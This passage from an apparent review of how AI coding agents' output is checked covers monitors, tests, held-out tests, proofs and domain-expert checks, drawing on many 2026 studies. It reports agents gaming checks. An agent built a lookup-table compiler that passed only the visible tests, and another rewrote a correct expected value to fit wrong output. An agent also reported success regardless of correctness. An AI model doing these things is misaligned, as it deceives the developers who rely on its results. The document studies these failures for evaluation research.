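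In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attached LivePlan, a monitor that compares an agent's sequence of actions with fixed patterns, to a simple coding agent and gave the agent 300 bug-fixing tasks. When a pattern appears, LivePlan has a language model write advice for the agent. The agent failed 152 of the tasks, and in 35 of those (23%) LivePlan never detected a pattern. Two experts read the 35 runs and found that the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, changed the right part wrongly, or fixed only some of the problem. In the other 117 failed tasks, LivePlan did detect a pattern, but its advice wasn't enough.

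Alternatively, a language model can inspect the run at intervals. Wang and colleagues tested fixed intervals on tasks the agent had already attempted without a monitor. The agent solved 23.9% of the tasks it had previously failed when the monitor inspected the run every three steps, and 14.2% when it did so every 15. At every interval tested, the agent again solved at least 88% of the tasks it had solved before. It may have failed the rest because of bad advice or ordinary variation between runs.

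Their own system, Cadence, adjusts the interval between inspections. If the agent seems to be making progress, Cadence adds a piece of advice and waits longer before inspecting again. If the agent seems stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the proposed step, has the agent retry with guidance, and inspects more often. With Cadence, one agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did alone, and another solved 47 more. These large gains come from a second model's reading of the code and the problem rather than from a fixed rule, and they depend partly on how capable that model is.

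If the model behind the agent misreads a task in the same way every time, even repeating the work won't reveal it. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, collected 1,750 runs on 50 bug-fixing tasks. In 1,000 of them, four models each attempted every task five times without special instructions. Mehta compared how often a model submitted a change with how often the change passed the project's tests:

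| Model | Runs that submitted a change | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five submissions and no passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Mehta calls the cases in the last column silent semantic failures. A monitor that checks whether the agent finished would give GPT-5 a perfect record and rank Gemini last, although Gemini solved more tasks than GPT-5. Newer models would probably solve more of these tasks.

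All five GPT-5 runs failed on 19 tasks, far more than bad luck would produce. If each run had an independent 44% chance of success, all five would have failed on about three tasks out of 50. Some tasks are harder than others, which explains part of the difference. Mehta also compared the failed changes and concluded that the models kept arriving at the same wrong fix. GPT-5's failed changes to the same task had 36% of their code vocabulary in common, compared with 5% for changes to different tasks. That comparison somewhat overstates how similar the fixes were, because two attempts at one bug will share file and function names even if their logic differs. Some of the projects' tests may also reject a correct fix, so the same correct answer would fail all five times. Whatever the explanation in a given case, five similar answers were no evidence that the tests would accept any of them.

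Simple warning signs did not reliably catch silent failures. A detector for repeated commands found all the tasks on which Gemini never submitted anything, but those failures were already obvious. Silent failures tended to come from shorter runs, though the correlation was weak (−0.26).

In the remaining 750 runs, Mehta tried to prevent the misreadings with an extra instruction. When the models had to state their understanding of the bug before editing, GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%, and the number of tasks with silent failures fell from 19 to 16. An agent that misreads the bug can repeat the misreading in its statement or test.

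## Tests and proofs

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one, so it can find semantic failures that schemas and type checkers miss. The comparison is easy to automate, but somebody has to supply the correct result without copying it from the code under test. Software researchers call this the oracle problem, because a test oracle is whatever determines whether a result is correct.

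### Where the right answer comes from

Suppose a tester at the shop works out the prices of two baskets from the ticket, which asks for 10% off baskets over £40. Version (d) of the code instead takes 10% off each item over £40:

| Basket | Right price | Price from the per-item code |
|---|---|---|
| One item at £50 | £45 | £45 |
| Two items at £30 | £54 | £60 |

With a single £50 item, both readings of the rule give £45, so the test passes. The two £30 items add up to £60, so the customer should pay £54. Neither item costs more than £40, so the per-item code charges the full £60 and the test fails.

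A test using the basket with two items is therefore enough to catch the fault, but an agent that misread the ticket probably won't write that test correctly. It may test only the £50 item, the obvious example if the rule is thought to apply to items. Or it may test the two £30 items but assert a price of £60, based on its misreading. The faulty code would then pass and a correct version would fail. More tests don't help if their expected prices all come from the same misreading.

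Tests can also take the program's earlier behaviour as the right answer. A project's existing tests mostly record what the code already did, so they can show that a change broke something, but not that a new discount is right. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models redo 212 small changes from the history of eight open-source projects. The projects' existing tests could run on 98–143 of these, depending on the model, and roughly 13–28% of those failed. Common causes were partial fixes, fixes to the wrong thing and deletions of unrelated code. The models, GPT-4o and two smaller ones, had one attempt at each change, so current agents would probably do better.

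Documentation is another source, and it can conflict with the code. In one task, the models had to write a function that counts the entries in a JSON object. According to its description, the function returns 0 if the input isn't an object. All three models followed the description, but the project developers' own code returns −1. (The models' versions didn't compile, for unrelated reasons.) Code that follows one version would fail a test based on the other, so somebody who knows how other programs use the function has to choose between them.

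Published reference results can settle some calculations, although in scientific software they sometimes contain the same mistake as the code.

### Tests that don't need a list of answers

In property-based testing, a developer states a property that every result should have, and a tool generates hundreds of random inputs in search of a counterexample. The developer doesn't have to work out individual prices. For the discount, two such properties are that customers never pay more than the total and never pay less than 90% of it. Both are true of the per-item code as well as the correct code, so the tool could try a million baskets without finding the fault.

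A stronger property is that the price is always either the full total or 90% of it. The per-item code breaks this rule for a basket with a £50 item and a £10 item, because it charges £55 when the only permitted prices are £60 and £54. But to state this property, a developer has to know that the discount applies to the whole basket or not at all, which is what the agent misread.

Metamorphic testing compares the program's outputs for two related inputs. If a customer replaces one £60 item with two £30 items, the price should stay the same. The per-item code charges £54 for the single item and £60 for the pair, so the test fails, and nobody has to calculate the correct price. The method is particularly useful when nobody knows the right answer. We may not know the length of the shortest route between two towns, but if every road runs both ways, it should be the same in each direction.

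The choice of relation matters as much as the choice of property. Changing the order of the items shouldn't affect the price either, but the per-item code passes that test. A relation can even catch the discounted gift cards in version (e). Adding a £20 gift card to a basket that already qualifies for the discount should raise the price by £20, but version (e) raises it by £18. Only someone who knows that the shop never discounts gift cards would think to write this test.

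Mutation testing checks the tests themselves by introducing small faults into the code and seeing whether the tests detect each altered version, called a mutant. If a tool replaces `total > 40` with `total >= 40`, tests that use the two baskets in the table above still pass, because neither basket costs exactly £40. The tool can find this gap without any information about the shop, but a developer has to read the ticket, conclude that a £40 basket gets no discount, and add that test. If an agent bases both the code and the tests on the same misreading, the tests may detect every mutant and get a perfect score even though the code is wrong.

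Even very capable models find it difficult to choose inputs that distinguish correct code from faulty code. In the benchmark *DVBench* (2026), agents write tests for computer hardware designs, and mutants are used to analyse how well those tests work. Of 50 failed runs by GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, 70% were traced to insufficient testing, 26% to errors in the agent's reference model (the program that calculates the expected outputs), and the rest to limits on simulation. These were selected failures from an earlier version of the evaluation, so the percentages don't show how often the model's tests fail. In one case, the design had to look up network addresses. The agent's tests for missing addresses never included two that matched in their last 16 bits but differed in the earlier ones, so they couldn't expose a design that compares only the last 16 bits. Testing many varied addresses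 would have helped only if they included such a pair.

### Tests the agent can't see

A held-out test is one that the agent never sees while it works. It needs a right answer like any other test, but the agent can't fit its code to that answer. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used held-out tests to measure how much visible ones can mislead. Their 30 tasks range from a program that reads JSON, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. The held-out tests combine those features without adding new requirements. The measure is

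gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler just looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. This compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

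The agent had earlier written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the search discarded it because the lookup table passed more of the visible tests. So a team that automatically keeps whichever version passes the most tests can replace a partly working program with a useless one.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. In one database, the code for joining two tables and the code for grouping rows each passed their own tests. But the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join, so queries that used both failed. This database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. (The task had only 11 held-out tests, so that percentage is rough.)

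Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21) because some short programs have complicated interactions and some long ones divide neatly into parts. Stronger models had smaller but nonzero gaps.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. That term fits the lookup table better than it fits the database, where the combined features may just have been too difficult for the agent. A small gap doesn't prove the code is good either, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

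Showing the agent some tests that combine features narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when the agent can write the right code but lacks the signal to do so, and can make results worse when combining the features is too hard for it.

A test suite can also leave out a whole type of requirement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passes a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. A C compiler should reject these, but Claude's compiled them. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so it doesn't test whether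 a compiler rejects invalid ones.

### Code that passes the tests and that maintainers reject

Held-out tests still cover only what their writers thought of. In a study published in March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide whether a project accepts a change. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects. Of the changes reviewed, 265 had passed the tests.

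Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own earlier decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers who had written what. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score is 34/68, or 50%.

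Even after the correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Across all tasks, including those where the agent failed the tests, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by tests. The correction isn't perfect, because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes and accepted them for that reason, which would have made the agents look worse by comparison.

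The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the reported problem or had bugs, and others broke unrelated code. Both are semantic failures that the tests missed. Other changes worked but were badly written, for instance too long or inconsistent with the project's standards. Project rules of the kind that SWE-CC turns into checks could have caught some of this last group without a maintainer, so the half that maintainers rejected doesn't measure how much work needs human judgement.

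METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable changes. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. Newer models may therefore have fewer changes rejected for style, but the study can't show whether they also have fewer that fail to solve the problem.

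### Agents that stop without a proper check

Agents sometimes don't write or run a suitable test even when it would have been easy. *CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined failures on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, such as administering a server or processing data. Each model attempted every task twice. GPT-5.4 then read each failed run and chose the one cause it judged most responsible.

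For four leading models of early 2026, between 47% and 60% of the failures fell under verification. This includes stopping too early, checking nothing or the wrong thing, and making a check too shallow to reveal the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex differed in how they failed:

| Cause | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The check was too shallow | 36% of failures | 10% |
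| There was no check, or an incorrect one | 20% | 47% |

A harness that forces the agent to run tests before finishing would help much more with missing checks than with shallow ones, so it might help GPT-5.3-Codex more than Opus. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) also lists shallow validation among the most frequent failures in bug-fixing runs, along with misdiagnosing the bug.

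Better checking would not necessarily turn half of the failures into successes. Every failed run contains a mistake in the work, and the label identifies the check that should have revealed it, but the agent would still have had to fix it. The labels were also chosen by a language model, and picking one is partly arbitrary when a failure has several causes.

Some of the failures may not have been the agents' fault. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found problems in 28 tasks, about a third of the benchmark. In 16 of these (57%), the tests didn't match the instructions. One task asked for a faster database query, but its tests also required the database file to remain identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned, so an agent could follow the instructions fully and still fail. Other tasks had broken because a package or website had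 changed since their release.

### Tests that reject correct code

A test that enforces an unstated requirement raises a false alarm. Suppose a developer at the shop stores prices in pence and tests that two £30 items cost `5400`. If the ticket and the surrounding code don't mention pence, an agent could reasonably return `54.0` and fail the test, even though it calculated the discount correctly.

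OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The benchmark has 731 public tasks based on past changes to real projects, and an automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. Researchers assisted by agents then judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, with five reviewing each flagged task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). The 30% estimate could be too low, because the filter may have missed broken tasks among the other 445.

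The audit found four main problems:

| Problem with the task | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The tests enforce details of the code that the description doesn't mention | Correct work fails |
| The description omits a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | Correct work fails |
| The description points towards the wrong behaviour | Correct work fails |
| The tests cover too little of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |

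The engineers named low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, so its tests missed faulty code as well as raising false alarms.

These faults arose because developers originally wrote the tests to confirm particular bug fixes, often after a long discussion with colleagues. The tests may depend on a function name or error message that the team agreed on in that discussion. They work well inside the project, but they were never meant to evaluate every possible solution.

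Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. In some of these cases the tests may have accepted incomplete work, and in others the model may have guessed the hidden requirement or remembered the original fix. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after an earlier audit found design faults in SWE-bench Verified and signs that models had already seen its tasks, but it has now withdrawn that recommendation.

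METR also checked for false alarms by having maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests. The maintainers found valid fixes on only one of 27 tasks. This low rate probably doesn't apply to tests that nobody has screened, because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes, and the 27 tasks came from only three projects.

### What a proof establishes

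Even a very good test suite covers only a finite number of baskets, whereas a formal proof can cover all of them. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, write the usual claim about a program P roughly like this:

for all s and t: if φ(s) holds and P, started in state s, finishes in state t, then ψ(s, t) holds

The precondition φ describes the permitted inputs, and the postcondition ψ describes the required result. The claim covers only runs that finish. A program that runs forever satisfies it for any φ and ψ, so termination needs a separate proof.

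An example is a loop that adds up all the whole numbers from N down to 1:

```python
def add_up(n):
    s = 0
    while n > 0:
        s = s + n
        n = n - 1
    return s
```

We want to prove that the result is N(N+1)/2 for every N ≥ 0. Suppose that at some point the running sum `s` is S and the counter `n` is M. We predict that the loop will end with S + M(M+1)/2. One pass through the loop changes S to S + M and M to M − 1, so the prediction becomes

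(S + M) + (M − 1)M/2 = S + M(M+1)/2

The prediction is the same as before. When the counter reaches 0, the prediction is S, which the function returns. At the start, S is 0 and M is N, so one line of algebra shows that the function returns N(N+1)/2 for infinitely many inputs.

A proof checker is a program that checks each step of a proof. A coding agent can write the proof without being trusted, because the checker will reject any faulty attempt. People still have to trust the checker, its description of the programming language, and the claim being proved.

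A proof about a program relies on a description of the programming language, and that description can be wrong. In an early version of Zhai and colleagues' rules for Python, dividing 7 by −3 left a remainder of 1, but real Python gives −2. A proof that used this rule could have been wrong about what the program does even if every step followed logically.

### Proofs that establish too little

The claim being proved causes more trouble, especially when the agent writes it. For example, an agent can restrict the claim about the summing loop to N ≤ 0. The loop then never runs and the function returns 0, so the proof is easy and valid, but it doesn't cover positive values of N.

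Agents sometimes write a claim that excludes inputs it should cover. Zhai and colleagues built KleverBench, a benchmark in which agents state and prove claims about small programs. In some versions, familiar symbols have new meanings, so a minus sign may mean addition. In one experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, 31 of 124 attempts on these versions wrongly excluded inputs. Written guidance from experts reduced this only to 26. KleverBench catches such claims by listing inputs that the precondition must allow. Someone has to choose those inputs, so the proof depends on a few well-chosen examples, as a test suite does.

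The discount has similar loopholes. Here are four possible claims, assuming that no price is negative:

| Claim | Per-item code (d) | Discounted gift cards (e) |
|---|---|---|
| The price is never more than the total | Provable | Provable |
| In baskets with exactly one item, the discount applies if the total is over £40 | Provable | Provable |
| In every basket, the discount applies to the total if it is over £40 | Not provable, because of baskets such as two £30 items | Provable |
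| In every basket, the discount applies as in the ticket but never to gift cards | Not provable | Not provable |

A developer who sees only the message "verified" can't tell which of these claims the agent proved.

Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, found the same problem in Dafny. In this language, programmers write preconditions and postconditions next to the code, and a tool tries to prove them. Seven openly available models attempted 11 programming-contest problems, with up to ten rounds of repair in some conditions. At its best, Gemma 4 31B produced verified programs for 10 of the 11.

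The researchers then ran verified programs on the contests' test cases. Several programs that had passed verification because their specifications were weak failed the tests. The researchers don't report how many, so we can't tell how far the verification rates overstate the number of correct programs. The tests caught errors that the proofs had missed, because the expected outputs came from the contest community and not from the model.

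A specification can also be incomplete despite an honest attempt to cover everything. In another of Zhai and colleagues' tasks, a function had to split text at spaces and similar characters. Python treats 29 characters as whitespace, but the specification originally listed only four. The proof covered only those four, so somebody had to compare the specification with Python's own behaviour to notice the omission.

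Another safeguard is a separate review of what each proof covers. Zhai and colleagues prepared 12 pairs of programs with proofs, one sound and one defective in each pair. The proof checker accepted all 24. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed them and identified all 12 defective ones without rejecting any sound ones. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%. The researchers also planted the defects themselves, and natural ones may be harder to find.

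### When a proof is worth the effort

Proofs are most useful when people can state the requirement briefly but the program has to obey it for a vast number of inputs. Zhai and colleagues studied the contracts (programs that hold and move money) of Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the blockchain Ethereum. An authorised guardian can pause these contracts in an emergency. While a contract is paused, certain operations must fail and leave its state unchanged. A person can read and judge this requirement in a minute, but an attacker can try any input and needs only one that violates it.

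With the researchers' guidance, an agent proved the requirement for six operations, and a human reviewer confirmed that the claims were right. The proofs cover inputs of up to about a billion bytes, far more possibilities than anyone could test. At first, the agent had proved one operation, a withdrawal, only for an empty list. After two rounds of feedback, the proofs covered lists of up to ten elements. They also assume that the contract never runs out of "gas", the fee that pays for each step of computation. These limits are part of the claim, so a reviewer can decide whether they matter, whereas a test suite rarely comes with an exact statement of what it leaves out.

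A proof would also have stopped the lookup-table compiler, because no table of stored outputs satisfies a claim about every C program. A verified C compiler, CompCert, does exist. But according to Erfan and colleagues, the verified code is more than three times the size of the compiler, and verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took eleven person-years.

Agents could greatly reduce the labour of writing proofs, since the checker catches their mistakes. Writing the claims to be proved is harder to delegate. Erfan and colleagues spent about 350 hours writing 60 small verified programs by hand, nearly six hours each, and they say that formulating precise postconditions was a large part of the difficulty.

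## Failures that only domain knowledge exposes

Even a good programmer may not notice when software that simulates particles or plans a factory's purchases gives a wrong result. The price of a discounted basket is easier to check, because most people could work it out from the shop's ticket.

### Physics code that runs without errors

Lattice quantum chromodynamics (lattice QCD) is a method for calculating the properties of protons and other particles made of quarks. Physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid and calculate how quarks move between its points. In *LQCDMASTER*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe LQCDMaster, a coding agent for this work that combines a language model with experts' notes and a tool for the hardest algebra. They gave it 70 tasks and compared each result with the result from a program a physicist had written by hand.

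All 70 of the agent's programs ran to the end. With GPT-5.4 as the model, 63 agreed with the reference to within about 10⁻¹². Three others differed from it only in their overall sign, and four were wrong in some other way. Gao and colleagues also list the problems that came up along the way:

| Problem | Cases | What found it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent labels or index order in the algebra | 2 | Static analysis, which examines code without running it |
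| An array of the wrong shape | 1 | Static analysis |
| A deviating output format or variable name | 2 | Criticism from a language model |
| An error in handling the program's state | 1 | A test run |
| A different convention for a sign or phase | 2 | Comparison with the expert's numbers |

Automatic repair fixed everything that mattered in the first four rows, but fixing the last row required the physicist's numbers. The list includes only two of the three sign mismatches and leaves out the four more serious failures, which also passed static analysis and a test run.

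All four concerned baryons, particles such as the proton that are made of three quarks. The program has to match every quark it creates at one grid point with one it removes at another, then add up all the permitted matchings with the right signs. A wrong matching still multiplies arrays of compatible shapes, so the program can run and produce a plausible curve for the wrong quantity.

The number of terms grows quickly, from 2 for a proton to 36 for a deuteron (a proton bound to a neutron) and 2,880 for a triton (a proton with two neutrons). LQCDMaster therefore leaves this algebra to an ordinary program, which builds the formula from a description of the particles, but the model still has to get the description right. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, only 7 of the 13 tasks on one type of meson measurement matched the reference, mainly because the model had specified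 the wrong kinds of quark. The program can then return a correct formula for the wrong particle, much as a type checker accepts 27 °C labelled as 27 kelvin.

The comparison with an expert's program caught everything, but an expert needs between one and eight hours to program one of these measurements, and the baryon tasks take longest. Writing a reference for every new task would use up the time the agent was meant to save. For one calculation that nobody had done before, Gao and colleagues compared the agent's program with a second, independently written one, and the two agreed within statistical uncertainty. This is good evidence against a coding error, though both programs could be based on the same misunderstanding of the physics. Gao and colleagues conclude that new types of calculation still need reference comparisons and human review.

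### Tests that share the code's mistake

Agents can also write their own reference calculations. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines how this goes wrong in finite element analysis, which engineers use to predict how structures bend, stretch or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces and solving the equations for all the pieces together. Six models attempted 17 tasks five times each in two harnesses, and could run and revise their code.

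In 249 cases, the agent submitted a finished program that failed the benchmark's own tests. Hamdi and colleagues looked for faults in how the agents had checked these programs and found six kinds, which often occurred together:

| Fault in the agent's checking | Failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It tested too few situations | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tried its program only on a cube aligned with the axes, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
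| It relied on general properties | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other things, as confirmation that its equations were right |
| Its code and reference calculation shared an error or an untested assumption | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both |
| It changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
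| It changed the code after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna broke a formula for permanent deformation in an edit that it never tested |
| Its test was too lenient | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

The aligned cube is like the basket with a single £50 item, where both readings of the discount give the same price. Several terms in the equations are zero on such a cube, so a mistake in one of them has no effect. An engineer would choose a distorted shape because it makes those terms nonzero. The symmetry check can also miss mistakes, because many wrong matrices are symmetric.

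Some of the six faults can be caught without an engineer. A harness can easily reject a program that differs from the last version tested. Of the 15 programs that agents changed after testing, 14 came from a harness that required only that the most recent command finish without an error. A harness can also flag when an agent changes an expected value, though a person may then have to decide whether the old or new value is right.

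The shared errors are harder to deal with because the agent's own results don't conflict with each other. The 71 cases are 28.5% of the 249 failed submissions, but only about 8% of all 926 programs the agents finished and submitted. These figures are approximate because language models assigned the labels. Three models labelled each failed submission separately and chose identical sets of labels for 104 of them, and a fourth model decided the rest.

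A separate tester helps if it doesn't inherit the coder's misreading of the task. In a further experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them from the task description, without seeing the source code. Of 85 submissions, 79 were correct. When the models swapped roles, 75 were correct. Working alone, Astra got 70 right and Fable 74, but neither could run code in that setting, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from having a second model.

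One of these runs shows how a tester with some knowledge of mechanics can find a bug that comparison with an exact solution misses. Fable's first program for a rubber-like material reproduced a known exact solution with an error of about 10⁻¹¹. Astra then tested the program by shifting every point on the object's boundary by the same amount. The inside should have moved with the boundary but didn't, and Fable traced the failure to a wrong derivative. Astra's test checked a general property, like the ones that misled GLM-5.2, but this one happened to involve the faulty code.

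### What scientific guidance changes

The finite element tasks each required a single function. In *SWE-bench Science*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 119 tasks in complete scientific projects, from chemistry to astronomy. In one chemistry task, the program converts its grid to different units but not the corresponding cutoff. In another, the agent must ensure that renumbering a molecule's atoms never changes its calculated symmetry.

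The agents could see some of the tests. Hidden tests then varied things like the scale, the order of the coordinates or the boundary conditions. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, scored 96.64% on the visible tests but passed all the hidden tests on only 47.90% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues sorted the failures of eight agents by mechanism. Adding up their counts gives 639 failures, apart from four attempts by Claude Opus 5 that never ran properly:

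| Mechanism | All eight agents | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The fix was incomplete or didn't fit the rest of the software | 211 (33%) | 21 |
| The agent used a wrong or incomplete scientific concept | 177 (28%) | 24 |
| The fix worked for the visible case but not for others governed by the same principle | 153 (24%) | 11 |
| The agent treated the symptom without finding the cause | 98 (15%) | 2 |

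Even in scientific software, the largest group consists of failures that also occur in ordinary programming, such as correcting one module and forgetting another that depends on it. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 48 failures in the first row and 6 in the third, while most other agents have about 20 in each. Because the boundaries between the groups are blurred, some of that difference may come from how the failures were sorted rather than from the model.

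If missing knowledge were the main problem, supplying it should help. For 91 of the tasks, Xu and colleagues could separate out extra scientific guidance, such as equations, expert diagnoses and suggested repair strategies. Two models attempted these tasks with and without it:

| Model | Solved with guidance | Solved without | Only with | Only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 | 33 | 8 | 12 |
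| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21 | 15 | 9 | 3 |

Without the guidance, the stronger model therefore did slightly better and the weaker one did worse. Neither difference is conclusive. If the guidance had no effect and each task in the last two columns was equally likely to fall in either one, a split at least as uneven as DeepSeek's would occur about 15% of the time, and one at least as uneven as GPT's about half the time. Xu and colleagues inspected GPT's runs and found signs that the guidance sometimes supplied a constraint missing from the code and sometimes led the agent to settle on the suggested explanation too early.

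The experiment suggests that adding a page of expert advice to the prompt can't replace a check. The hidden tests applied the experts' knowledge whether or not the agent used it. The experiment doesn't show that strong models can do without scientific knowledge, because both conditions included the definitions and constraints that make each task well defined, and the models had learned a lot of science in training.

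### Business errors that produce no error message

Most companies keep their orders, stock, purchases and staff records in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, gave a coding agent access to one for a fictional company. The agent wrote and ran its own scripts to carry out tasks such as filling two customers' orders for office chairs within a budget. It did well on simple tasks, but four types of failure appeared as the tasks became harder:

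- **A crude shortcut.** Company policy allowed orders only from American suppliers. The agent's script searched for supplier names containing "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst", although the database had a field for each supplier's country.
- **An invented fact.** The agent had to write off circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that wet boards must have been in a fridge, searched for a fridge that didn't exist, found no boards there and concluded that somebody had already thrown them away.
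- **An ignored rule.** A policy said that an employee's days off should be consecutive, but the agent scattered them.
- **False confidence.** The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the last failure to the feedback the agent gets. If a script uses a field name that doesn't exist, the system raises an exception, and the agent can correct the script. But if the script orders from a Canadian supplier called Northern Lighting, the system saves the order and confirms the save, because the order is a valid record and nothing has compared it with the policy.

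The study covered only 20 scenarios with two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gives no counts for the four types. Its examples are still useful because none of them required knowledge the agent couldn't get. The agent had the policies in its prompt and could have looked up the countries and the location of the boards. A short program could have compared the supplier's country with the policy before the order went out.

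Sun and Hansen (2026), in *BC-Bench*, provide counts for a similar kind of software. Their benchmark has 101 real bugs from Microsoft's Business Central, an ERP system with its own programming language, AL. Claude Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot attempted each bug five times. It failed in 176 of the 505 attempts, as follows:

| Outcome | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent ran out of time | 4 |
| The code didn't build | 10 |
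| The agent edited the wrong files | 52 |
| It edited a right file in the wrong place | 32 |
| It edited the right place but got the fix wrong | 78 |

Although the agents had no compiler to check their work, 92% of the failed attempts produced code that built. Access to a compiler would therefore have made little difference to most of these failures. The "right" files and places are those that Microsoft's developers changed.

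Sun and Hansen examined the 78 wrong fixes by hand. They classed 36 as incomplete, 34 as incorrect business logic, such as a wrong condition or calculation, and 8 as misuse of the programming language or its libraries. Incorrect business logic was the recorded problem in about 19% of all failures, though an agent that edits the wrong file may also have misunderstood the business. Repeated attempts were not a reliable safeguard, since on two of the bugs the agent produced exactly the same wrong fix all five times.

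### A cheap order that arrives too late

Planning tasks can combine several of these problems, since every record in a plan can be valid even though the plan can't work. For example, a factory's plan might schedule assembly for Monday when the parts don't arrive until Thursday. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) introduces ERP-Bench, a benchmark of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks whose automated checks include whether supplies arrive in time.

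In one of the easier tasks, four customers want 32 sound-absorbing panels, due in six to eight days, and the warehouse has 27. The panels sell for $442.85. A company rule requires a margin of at least 28.7% on newly bought panels, which means that their cost may not exceed 71.3% of the selling price. Four suppliers make offers:

| Price per panel | Delivery | Minimum order | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
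| $143.53 | 18 days | 18 | Arrives too late |
| $253.30 | 12 days | 9 | Arrives too late |
| $278.72 | 6 days | 11 | None |
| $380.63 | 3 days | 3 | The margin is only 14% |

The company is five panels short. An agent that buys the cheapest panels misses every deadline, and one that orders exactly five from the fastest supplier breaks the margin rule. The reference solution buys 11 panels from the third supplier. A buyer would notice the late delivery at once, but a program that compares two dates would also catch it.

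Across 15,000 attempts by several models, agents satisfied all the hard constraints in 25.9% and found the best possible plan in 17.4%. These averages include agents that clicked through the web pages, which generally did worse than those that wrote code. Plans that met every constraint scored an average of 93.4 out of 100 for closeness to the best one. Agents were much better at weighing costs than at meeting all the constraints at once. Some constraints were in the instructions, and others were scattered among the company's records, for example in notes on a supplier.

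Ten people with at least five years' experience of ERP systems supplied the knowledge behind these tasks. They spent about 20 hours in interviews and another 20 reviewing early versions of the tasks. From this, Rana and Ivanov derived 29 patterns of work and wrote the rules of each as mathematical constraints. An average of 84 checks apply to each of the 300 tasks, and they all run without an expert.

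### What the expert supplies

These cases involve several kinds of knowledge, which differ in how easily somebody can write them down before the agent starts work:

| What the expert supplies | Example | Can somebody write it down in advance? |
|---|---|---|
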